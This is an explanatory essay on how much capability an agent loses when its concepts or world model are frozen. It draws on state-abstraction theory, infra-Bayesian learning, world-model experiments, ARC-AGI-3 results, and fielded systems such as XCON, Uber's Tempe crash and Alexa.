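With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the agent can lose at most 8 out of a possible 20. If it looks further ahead, with γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 200, but the agent can earn at most 100, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. To keep the same proportional guarantee, the designer has to make the groups more uniform as the agent looks further ahead.

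The guarantee is much weaker if the designer groups states by behavior, meaning their immediate rewards and their chances of leading to every other group. The bound then grows with the number of states and the cube of 1/(1 − γ). In a task with only 100 states and γ = 0.95, it guarantees nothing unless the rewards and probabilities of grouped states agree to within about 0.00001. This matters for frozen ontologies because a designer is more likely to know how two situations behave than what a perfect agent could earn from each.

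These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be smaller. Abel and colleagues tested the grouping by value on five small tasks. One was a grid ten squares high and four wide, where the agent earns its reward at the top and should always move up. Grouping each row cuts 40 states to 10 without reducing the agent's reward, because the same action is best everywhere in a row. In a task with 100 randomly linked states, many plans were nearly as good as the best one, and performance declined smoothly as the groups became coarser.

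In a taxi task, where the agent must pick up passengers and take them to their destinations, performance instead stayed the same until ε reached about 0.025 and then dropped steeply. Abel and colleagues explain that once grouping removes information critical to the goal, the agent can't finish the job and receives no reward. A designer who gradually makes an ontology coarser and sees no harm may therefore be close to a sudden failure, at least in tasks that reward only completion.

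### Can feedback correct a wrong model?

One reply is that an agent doesn't need a correct model, because it can see the results of its actions and adjust. For example, the corridor agent kept walking until it saw the right-end signal. Similarly, the repair robot can try repair A first and repair B if A fails, which will fix every machine in at most two attempts, and in 1.4 on average.

But the robot's model gives it no reason to do this. After repair A fails, the robot still classifies the machine only as "faulty", just as it did before. Suppose it has tried each repair 100 times, with 60 successes for repair A and 40 for repair B, and estimates their success rates from those attempts. When it meets a machine with fault B, it will keep trying repair A until that repair's success rate falls below 40 percent, which takes 51 failures in a row. With 1,000 earlier attempts at each repair and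 the same success rates, it takes 501, so more experience makes the robot slower to correct itself.

A designer can add a rule against repeating a failed repair. This works if the robot gets a second attempt, but not if the wrong repair destroys the machine. The rule also lets the robot use its memory to distinguish the faults, because the machines that are still faulty after repair A are exactly those with fault B. A designer who wants to freeze the agent's ontology has to decide whether the agent may use its history this way.

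The robot's problem is a general one. The meaning of "faulty" depends on what the robot has just done, because any machine still faulty after repair A has fault B. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) shows that when an agent learns from grouped states, its observations may not be independent samples, as many proofs about learning assume. It cites an earlier finding that R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by treating unfamiliar situations as highly rewarding, loses its performance guarantees when combined with any kind of state abstraction. The paper restores a guarantee for similar algorithms when the states in each group behave almost alike, with an allowance for their remaining differences. This helps a designer whose groups meet that condition, but the states grouped as "faulty" are not almost alike.

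An agent that lacks a concept can also stop receiving the feedback that would correct its estimates. Suppose the pump robot's first ten weeks are all humid and the pump fails in five of them. The robot estimates the failure rate at 0.5 and, at a price of 0.40 per service, starts servicing the pump every week. Since a service prevents failures, the robot never again observes how the pump behaves without one, and its estimate stays at 0.5. A robot that had the concept of humidity could notice that it had no records from dry weeks, and could skip a service in a dry week to see whether the pump fails.

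Economists have studied this loop between beliefs and actions. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) model an agent that repeatedly takes an action, observes the consequence and updates a possibly misspecified model by Bayes' rule. They point out that earlier general results assumed the agent's action eventually settles, but sometimes it does not.

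Feedback can therefore solve the problem for tasks in which mistakes are visible, minor and reversible. Even then, someone has to build the agent to act on feedback routinely, because its frozen model may otherwise lead it to do something else.

### Every usable model is coarse

A second reply is that all agents leave things out. No robot tracks every atom of a machine, because it would never finish planning. *Near Optimal Behavior* gives the example of a robot that moves objects, where the number of states to consider grows exponentially with the number of objects. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on the same results to argue that, in general, grouping states can greatly reduce the computation needed to make decisions while keeping behavior close to optimal. A good grouping may also be reusable. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* examines whether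 an abstraction learned in one task speeds up finding the best policy in a related one.

The loss formula compares the frozen agent with one that sees everything. A fairer comparison is with the description w that the same agent would have come to use if it were free to change its concepts. Since w will also be coarse, the loss is usually smaller than the formula gives. It can even be negative for a while, because an agent that splits "faulty" into twenty types of fault has far fewer records of each and may choose worse repairs until it has collected more.

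However, the reply doesn't show that a frozen ontology is harmless, because only an unfrozen agent can separate two situations it has grouped together when the grouping starts to worsen its decisions. The results on state abstraction also depend on someone having grouped the right states. Abel and colleagues argue that approximate grouping needs less knowledge than exact grouping, but in their experiments they built the groups by solving each task first. A designer who freezes an ontology before the agent begins work has no such solution to work from. For a distinction that nobody has thought of, ε is unknown, so the designer can't use the bound to calculate how much the agent stands to lose.

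### Learning without a true hypothesis

Some researchers have tried to build learners that do not need a true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that such learners are important because misspecification is hard to avoid when an environment contains other agents. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If both players adopt such strategies, each faces a strategy they had ruled out.

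The usual response is an agnostic guarantee, in which the learner assumes nothing about the environment and is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak report that these guarantees are difficult to obtain outside supervised learning, where a system learns from labeled examples, and that in reinforcement learning they usually require a prohibitive amount of data. An agnostic guarantee would not help the repair robot much either, because if all the strategies in its class respond only to "faulty", the best of them succeeds 60 percent of the time.

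In robust control, the designer gives the agent a set of possible models, and the agent chooses the plan whose worst result across the set is best. Suppose the repair robot has a third repair that fixes either fault in 55 percent of cases. A robot that trusts its records will prefer repair A, which succeeds 60 percent of the time. A robust robot that allows for any mixture of the two faults will choose the third repair, because repair A would never work if all the machines had fault B. Its success rate is 5 points lower than repair A's if the mixture stays the same, but it doesn't fall if the mixture changes. The robust robot still can't tell the faults apart, so it succeeds 45 points less often than a robot that can.

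Infra-Bayesianism extends this idea to learning. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents it as a solution to the problem of misspecified priors. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what will happen, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions. Such a hypothesis describes the environment only partly, and it is true if the environment stays inside the set. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected result within the set.

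This is a real advance for an agent with a frozen ontology. The pump robot has no concept of humidity, but it can express the hypothesis that each week's failure rate is between 0.1 and 0.5, which is true every week. Hypotheses can be even less complete. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) includes a class of hypotheses that specify a recommended action in each state, predict something about its results, and predict nothing about the other actions. The repair robot could use one of these to represent "replacing the motor works at least 95 percent of the time" without explaining why the other repairs sometimes fail.

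Even with a true hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian robot cannot distinguish humid weeks from dry ones. At a service price of 0.40, it compares a certain cost of 0.40 with a possible cost of 0.50 and services the pump every week. It therefore pays as much as the robot that wrongly believed the rate was always 0.5. Servicing every week would be the right policy if every week became humid, but as long as half the weeks are dry, it costs 0.15 a week more than the policy of a robot that understands humidity.

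The mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Kosoy and Pathak measure a learner's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark. Their benchmark is the best result an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not what an adversary would choose within it. They give an efficient algorithm for a special case, with regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. For the pump, however, the benchmark is a cost of 0.40 a week, so a robot can have no regret in this sense and still suffer the full loss caused by the missing concept. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several small generalizations of their special case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them are unlikely to exist.

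In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In their main test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has some chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent starts with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one and prepares for the worse case.

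| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent with the wrong expectation suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution. Choosing the worse arm of a safe pair loses 0.4 on average, so its regret of 39.6 is equivalent to making that choice 99 times, compared with once for the Bayesian agent.

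The experiment tests bad probabilities, not missing concepts. Aryal and colleagues call the Bayesian agent's prior "severely misspecified", but its hypotheses included risky worlds, and the agent only gave them low probability. Both agents could represent a trap and knew which arm would have it if there was one. An agent with no concept of a trap would need a much looser hypothesis, allowing either arm to lose 1,000 for reasons the agent could not represent. Both arms would then have the same worst case, so the agent would have no grounds for choosing between them.

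## Experiments in which the environment changes or is new

The repair robot and the pump robot are invented examples, and the sizes of their losses depend on invented numbers. Researchers can measure such losses by changing an environment while an agent is working in it, or by putting the agent in an environment it has never seen.

### One path closes, another opens

An early experiment of this kind used Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990 as a design for agents that learn a world model and plan with it while they act. *Reinforcement Learning*, his later textbook with Andrew Barto, tests Dyna agents in two mazes. IntroRL's *Chapter 8 Planning & Learning* reruns both tests in code.

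In the blocking maze, a wall with a gap at its right end separates the start from the goal, and the shortest route takes 10 moves. After 1,000 moves, the experimenters close the gap and open one at the left end, which lengthens the shortest route to 16 moves. The agent is Dyna-Q. Its model stores what happened the last time the agent took each action in each square. The agent walks to the old gap, hits the wall, corrects its model and finds the new route after some wandering.

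The shortcut maze starts with only the 16-move route. After 3,000 moves, the experimenters open a gap on the right, which creates a 10-move route, and leave the left gap open. Dyna-Q never finds the shorter route. Its model still has a wall where the new gap is, so all its plans lead left, and the left route keeps working as predicted. The agent makes some random moves, but if each move has a 10% chance of being in one of the four directions at random, the chance of five random moves to the right in a row, enough to bring it below the gap, is about one in 100 million. More planning makes the discovery less likely because the agent follows its outdated model more closely.

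Sutton and Barto's remedy is a second agent, Dyna-Q+. When it plans, it adds a bonus of κ√τ to the reward for an action, where τ is the number of moves since it last tried that action and κ is a small constant. The bonus eventually grows large enough that Dyna-Q+ retries even moves that a wall had blocked, and so it finds the shortcut.

Both of these agents can update their models. An agent with a frozen model would visibly fail in the blocking maze, because it would keep walking into a wall. In the shortcut maze it would behave like Dyna-Q, reaching the goal every time by a route 60 percent longer than necessary, without making a wrong prediction. A designer who estimates the capability lost to freezing by counting failures will therefore detect the loss when a path closes but miss it when a shorter one opens. The pump robot that services its pump every week has a similar problem. To see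 what such an agent is missing, the designer has to compare it with an agent that explores.

### Doors, keys and lava

From 2019, the US defense research agency DARPA funded SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme on unforeseen changes. Some teams built games and simulators containing changes they kept secret, and others built agents that had to notice the changes and adapt.

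In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested an agent called WorldCloner on such changes in small grid worlds. Its world model is a list of rules, each with conditions, an action and an effect. One rule might be that if the agent stands at the locked door with the yellow key and tries the lock, the door unlocks.

Once the agent has learned its task, the experimenters switch off learning and use the world model's rules to detect changes in the environment. If the same rule fails twice in a row, learning starts again. The agent can correct a rule from a single observation, and it then retrains on a mixture of real experience and experience simulated from the corrected rules. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the same design, in which the agent relies on its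 trained behavior before a change and more on its world model afterward.

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard learning method that uses no world model, and with DreamerV2, whose world model is a neural network. The table shows how many real steps each agent took, after a change, to come within 5 percent of its final performance.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
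| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

A correctable world model cut adaptation time by roughly half or more in the two cases where the old solution stopped working. When the lava became harmless and opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 behaved like Dyna-Q and did not find the shortcut in the 2.5 million steps Balloch and colleagues gave it. DreamerV2 trains its policy only on experience that its world model generates, and that model still predicted death in the lava. Because the longer route still worked, the agent never went near the lava and never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model. The other two agents found the shortcut because their behavior varied slightly from trip to trip, but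 they needed more than 25,000 steps to react.

None of the three agents was permanently frozen, but we can infer how a frozen one would have done. With the wrong key it would never get through the door, and with deadly lava on its route it would die every time. With harmless lava it would keep its old score of about 0.972, compared with 0.991 for an agent that takes the shortcut. This 2 percent difference greatly understates the missed improvement. The standard reward in these grids starts at 1 and falls slightly with every step, so if the scores are plain rewards, the old route is about three times as long as the new one.

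The experiment is small, with eight-by-eight grids and figures averaged over three runs that varied a lot. WorldCloner's rule learner also received the type, color and position of every object, so it did not have to identify objects such as doors from an image.

### Changed rules and new kinds of object

The agents in these experiments can represent every change with their old vocabulary. A wall becomes an opening, or lava stops being deadly, but the agent can already represent openings, lava and death. Balloch and colleagues explicitly assume that what the agent can observe and do stays the same. An agent must be able to revise its laws to pass these tests, but it might still pass them all with a frozen vocabulary.

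WorldCloner writes new rules, but always about the same list of features, such as an object's color or whether a door is locked. Its results are therefore evidence that an agent can recover from sudden changes without new concepts, provided the designer chose the right features.

A harder test would be a new kind of object, such as a door that opens only for an agent that has already stepped on a certain tile. WorldCloner has no feature that records where it has been. Its rules can have uncertain effects, as in Balloch and colleagues' example of a sticky lock that takes several tries, so it would probably model this lock as sticky too. The corridor agent similarly attributed a missing cell to slipping feet. WorldCloner might still get through the door occasionally, but it wouldn't plan to visit the tile first.

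The same distinction applies outside games. If a delivery company's vans become slower, its routing agent has to change a number in its model. If the city closes a bridge, the agent has to change a fact or a rule. If the company buys drones, the agent may need to start representing altitude and wind, and only this last change tests its ontology.

Research on world models rarely tests what happens when the rules change in the middle of a task. In the standard formulation, as Zhu sets it out, an environment's rules may differ between episodes but stay fixed within each one. This assumption makes the mathematics manageable, but it is also one reason why few studies directly compare fixed and updated models.

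### Training inside a fixed model of Minecraft

The best evidence that a fixed world model can support a capable agent comes from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large world built from blocks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to look for diamonds in the game. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get one.

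Dreamer 4 first learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The experimenters then froze the network that makes the predictions, and the agent practiced inside it, updating only the parts that choose actions and estimate future reward. The agent never played the real game during training.

The agent played 1,000 hour-long test episodes, each in a newly generated world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7 percent. An agent built on Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of episodes. Practice inside a frozen model can therefore make an agent perform much better than imitation alone does.

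Hafner and colleagues also tried updating the whole network during this practice. They report that this brought only small additional benefits and needed more computation. This is one of the few recent comparisons between a fixed and an updated world model, along with the Pong experiment, in which the predicting network stopped learning partway through training.

But the updated version of Dreamer 4 trained only on the same recordings and its own simulated experience, so updating could improve its use of old information but could not add new information about Minecraft. The game's rules also stayed the same between training and testing, and although each test world had a new landscape, it was made of the same kinds of blocks. Like the chess and Go results, this result suggests that freezing the world model does little harm to performance when the world stays as it was in the training data.

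An earlier agent in the same series kept learning from the game itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every Dreamer agent trained on Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million steps. Comparing this result with 0.7 percent would be misleading, because it counts the agents that ever found a diamond, not the share of episodes in which they did, and because those agents had simpler controls for making tools. Hafner and colleagues list small amounts of corrective data from the live game as a promising next step for Dreamer 4.

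Another of their experiments comes closer to testing new kinds of object. Most of Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, which has forests and oceans. Two other regions, the Nether and the End, have different blocks, items and scenery. A model trained only on Overworld footage made poor predictions when it started from a picture of the Nether. Another model was trained on footage of all three regions, but with the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the Overworld. Its predictions of the effects of actions in the Nether and the End achieved 76 to 80 percent of the improvement that a full record of actions would have brought, depending on the measure of image quality.

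Freezing a world model reduces an agent's capability less when the training data is broad, because the model already contains more of the things that will matter later. Watching those things may be enough, without the agent having acted on them or seen anyone's control inputs. A designer who freezes a model after broad training could reasonably expect it to have fewer gaps than any handwritten list of things to include.

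This doesn't help with things that don't exist yet. Minecraft's developers regularly add blocks and creatures, and old recordings can't include future additions. Nobody wrote down the concepts that Dreamer 4's network uses, so freezing it also doesn't give a designer understood terms in which to write a goal. The evidence that freezing a world model loses little capability therefore comes from a kind of model that provides little of freezing's intended benefit.

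### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests what an agent does when it can't know in advance which things will matter. It is a set of games without stated rules or goals, and the agents of Zhao and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues played them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

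Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the environments is based on this criterion and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

The score rewards quick learning as well as success. For each level, it divides the human baseline's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1 percent. Later levels count for more. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest model score on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish, at 0.50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40 percent, GPT-5.4 0.20 percent and Grok 4.20 0.10 percent.

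Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one new model on those games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The scores differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with its developer's tools.

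The harness can affect scores more than the model's reasoning setting does. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness.

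The most recent results are from December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with a provider adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. The winning programs are open source and can run offline, so learning unfamiliar games does not require the largest companies' services.

A frozen agent would have to compete with these systems, which build new models quickly. In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Its notes contained a shorthand it had invented for each game to record details such as the lengths of mechanisms and the order in which to extend them. In another setup, where it could write and run code, it played a maze-like game with guards. It first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added rules for combat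 and later a model of the moving patrols. ARC Prize also found a program that checked the agent's predictions against what it observed. If a designer had frozen the vocabulary after the first of these programs, the agent could have found its way through the maze but would have had no concept of a guard.

How much these games test an agent's ontology depends on what counts as a new concept. The designers limited the games to ideas they regard as basic to human thought, including lasting objects, simple geometry and physics, and things that pursue goals. An agent with a frozen list of these ideas might do well if it could combine them freely, but an agent whose list stopped at particular objects, such as walls and doors, probably would not. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world, although a game is not a closed task for a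 player who has not seen its rules.

Some of the difficulty may come from seeing the grid rather than from grasping concepts. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although the copies are not exact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial. The ARC Prize Foundation, however, takes one of its own tests as evidence that perception was not the limiting factor. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game once it had a specially built harness. The same harness left the score at zero on another game, and the foundation concludes that such harnesses are not a useful way to measure progress toward general AI. It also warns against judging that progress by the public games, because they are easier than the private ones and nobody can ensure that designers have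 not used them in their work. This warning applies to the results of Zhao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues too.

None of these tests compares an agent whose ontology is frozen with one that can revise it. Opus 4.6 in March was as free to form concepts as Astra was in September, but much worse at it, so the rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent does not measure the value of being allowed to form them.

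Freezing an agent's ontology can't lower its score by more than it would have scored without the freeze. In March, the best model could have lost at most half a percentage point on the semi-private games. By September, in the Standard harness, it could have lost at most 62.7 points. The actual loss could be far smaller, but the maximum possible loss rises as unrestricted agents get better at forming concepts.

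Pan and colleagues' concept book would make a direct test fairly simple. An experimenter could let the agent play half of the games, then copy the book, forbid new entries in one copy, and have the agent play the remaining games once with each copy. The agent should still be allowed to correct the frozen copy's rules about objects it already knows, as WorldCloner can. Otherwise the experiment would again mix the capability lost to fixed laws with the capability lost to a fixed vocabulary.

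## Fixed ontologies in fielded systems

The history of products that companies have run for years on concepts chosen by designers is another source of evidence. It is easy to misread because hand-written concepts, which a person put into the system, can still be open to change, while frozen concepts are not. Dreamer 4 practiced in a frozen model of Minecraft, but its concepts came from training. People wrote all the concepts in XCON, a program that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from 1980, and kept rewriting them.

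A product can also perform badly because it learns poorly from data, whatever its concepts are. One way to separate these causes is to ask whether permission to revise the concepts, a better way of producing them, or a better learner using the same concepts would have prevented the problem.

### A computer configurer and its upkeep

DEC's customers could choose from a wide variety of components for a VAX computer. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, explains that some orders combined incompatible parts and others lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed production, and many attempts to automate the work had failed.

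XCON, originally called R1, took a customer's order, added whatever was missing and drew diagrams showing where each part should go. McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes a version with data on 420 components. Each belonged to one of 15 classes, such as cabinet, cable or power supply, and was described using a set of about 50 attributes, such as voltage and width. The program also had 772 rules for putting components together. For example, one tape drive could control up to seven others, so if an order had too many for one controller, the program added a part that turned another drive into a controller. It rarely had to try alternatives, because a rule determined what to do at almost every step.

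Configuring a single order is close to a closed-world task, since DEC decides which parts exist and how they fit together. But DEC kept bringing out new products, so the task did not stay closed over a year. Polit gives the number of rules as about 750 when the program arrived at DEC in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day.

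XCON seems to have been worth the effort. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and was thought to save DEC $25 million a year. It is unclear whether that figure accounts for maintenance, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of such a system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from McDermott's university before they could maintain XCON themselves. When DEC introduced a related program for its salespeople, the XCON team had no time to maintain it, so the company had to train others. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

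How much would DEC have lost if it had frozen XCON instead? The share of rules that changed doesn't answer this directly, because some rules matter for nearly every order and others for very few. But a small gap in the program's knowledge could affect many orders. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, puts a typical system at about 90 components. If each of them independently had a 1 percent chance of being too new for the program, about 60 percent of orders would contain at least one part that it did not know. (Real orders are less scattered than this, since most customers buy the same basic parts.)

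Most of that loss would come from freezing the database entries and rules rather than the vocabulary, because a new disk drive usually needs only a new entry or rule. Only a component that the 15 classes and 50 attributes cannot describe needs a new concept. The 50 percent figure counts changed rules, and some of those changes were probably corrections of old mistakes. An XCON with a frozen vocabulary but editable entries and rules would therefore have lost less than the figure suggests, perhaps much less.

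XCON also became harder to maintain as it grew. In 1980, McDermott thought that extending a program built from separate rules was "quite easy". Seven years later, Soloway and colleagues found that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change. By then, DEC was writing a successor in RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

The telephone company AT&T later tried another remedy for its own products, a program called PROSE. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes how PROSE keeps nearly all product knowledge in one place, as descriptions instead of instructions. Developers build new concepts by combining old ones, and the software flags many contradictions before anyone uses the new concepts. Its description language is deliberately limited and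 has no general way to say "or" or "not", but Wright and colleagues had no major problems describing AT&T's equipment with it. Preparing a factory order for one product had taken seven to fourteen days by hand, and PROSE could do it at the push of a button.

PROSE made each change easier but did not reduce the number of changes. For some AT&T products, the rate of change approached DEC's. According to Wright and colleagues, the worst problem was that the maintainers could not choose when to make changes, because a configurator can't produce valid orders for a new product until that product has been added to it.

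Even when people keep an ontology current, the work takes labor and some rules are out of date between updates. Suppose half the rules need changing each year, a different rule each time, with the changes spread evenly over the year. If the maintainers issue one update a year, an average of 25 percent of the rules will be out of date. With monthly updates, the average falls to about 2 percent. A designer who forbids an agent to revise its own concepts but lets people revise them must also choose how often to update, and can estimate the share of concepts that will be out of date if the rate of change is known.

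### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had predicted in the seconds before the collision.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes an ontology with four classes of object: vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". The software used an object's class to assign it a goal, then used the goal and the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. It assigned "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

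Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. An object that had just received a new label therefore had no past movement, as far as the prediction was concerned. This is what happened as Herzberg crossed:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
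| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The software did have a concept of a pedestrian, but it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her speed and direction if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it never classified her as one. (Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the labels that the system gave her, which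 conflicts with this.)

Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It had first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so it went 4.4 seconds without predicting a collision. Uber's software normally limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Stopping from 45 mph within those limits takes about 42 meters, which is just over two seconds of travel at that speed. (This calculation uses the NTSB's figures and ignores any delay in the brakes.) The car would have had room to stop if the system had correctly predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before impact, but not at 1.5 seconds.

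The braking policy then used up most of the remaining time. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the collision was still avoidable, it then braked up to its limits. If not, it sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment the system recognized the emergency would not have prevented the collision, but by a rough calculation it would have cut the impact speed to around 20 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

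The braking policy was partly a response to bad predictions. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake for no reason. A system that predicted better would have needed the delay less.

The operator, who was the last safeguard, had been looking down toward her phone and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It separately found that Uber had not adequately managed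 the known risk that its system might misclassify someone crossing mid-block.

The way the software handled its concepts was one of several causes of Herzberg's death, but a missing concept was not. Its designers had included a category for everything else, but they made the dangerous assumption that an unknown object would stay where it was. Assuming that it might move in any direction would have made the car slow down for many harmless objects. The designer of a DNA synthesizer faces the same choice over unlisted sequences.

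Earlier road testing had not exposed the problem in time. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, most of them minor rear-end collisions. According to Smart Cities Dive, the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. Collisions in which other drivers ran into the back of the car provide little evidence of how it treats a person crossing in front of it.

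After the crash, Uber changed the software so that its predictions used an object's tracking history, and enabled automatic braking to reduce the force of a collision. It also made Volvo's safety systems available while its own software was driving. None of these changes required a new kind of object in the ontology.

### From Alexa to Alexa+

The designers of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa gave up part of its hand-written ontology. Originally, developers listed the intents a feature could handle (the things a user might want), the details each intent needed, such as a time for setting an alarm, and some sample phrases. A trained model matched the user's words to an intent, and ordinary code carried it out.

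Training helped Alexa recognize new wordings but could not add new intents. If nobody had written an intent that connected alarms with the weather, "wake me when the rain stops" could not work, even if Alexa transcribed it correctly. Developers could add a fallback for requests that matched no intent, but it could do little more than ask the user to try again. Users had to learn which requests worked, and developers had to write more intents to fill the gaps.

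Amazon's researchers designed the Alexa Meaning Representation Language, which represents a request as a graph of actions and objects from one shared ontology. This made it easier to express requests that combined several areas, such as music and restaurants, but people still had to build the ontology.

Alexa+, which Amazon announced in February 2025, uses large language models to interpret requests and decide which services to call. It can converse more freely and handle requests with several steps, even if no developer anticipated the combination. The services are still structured, so to switch on a lamp, the assistant has to send a defined command to a defined device. It can discuss an unconnected lamp but can't turn it on.

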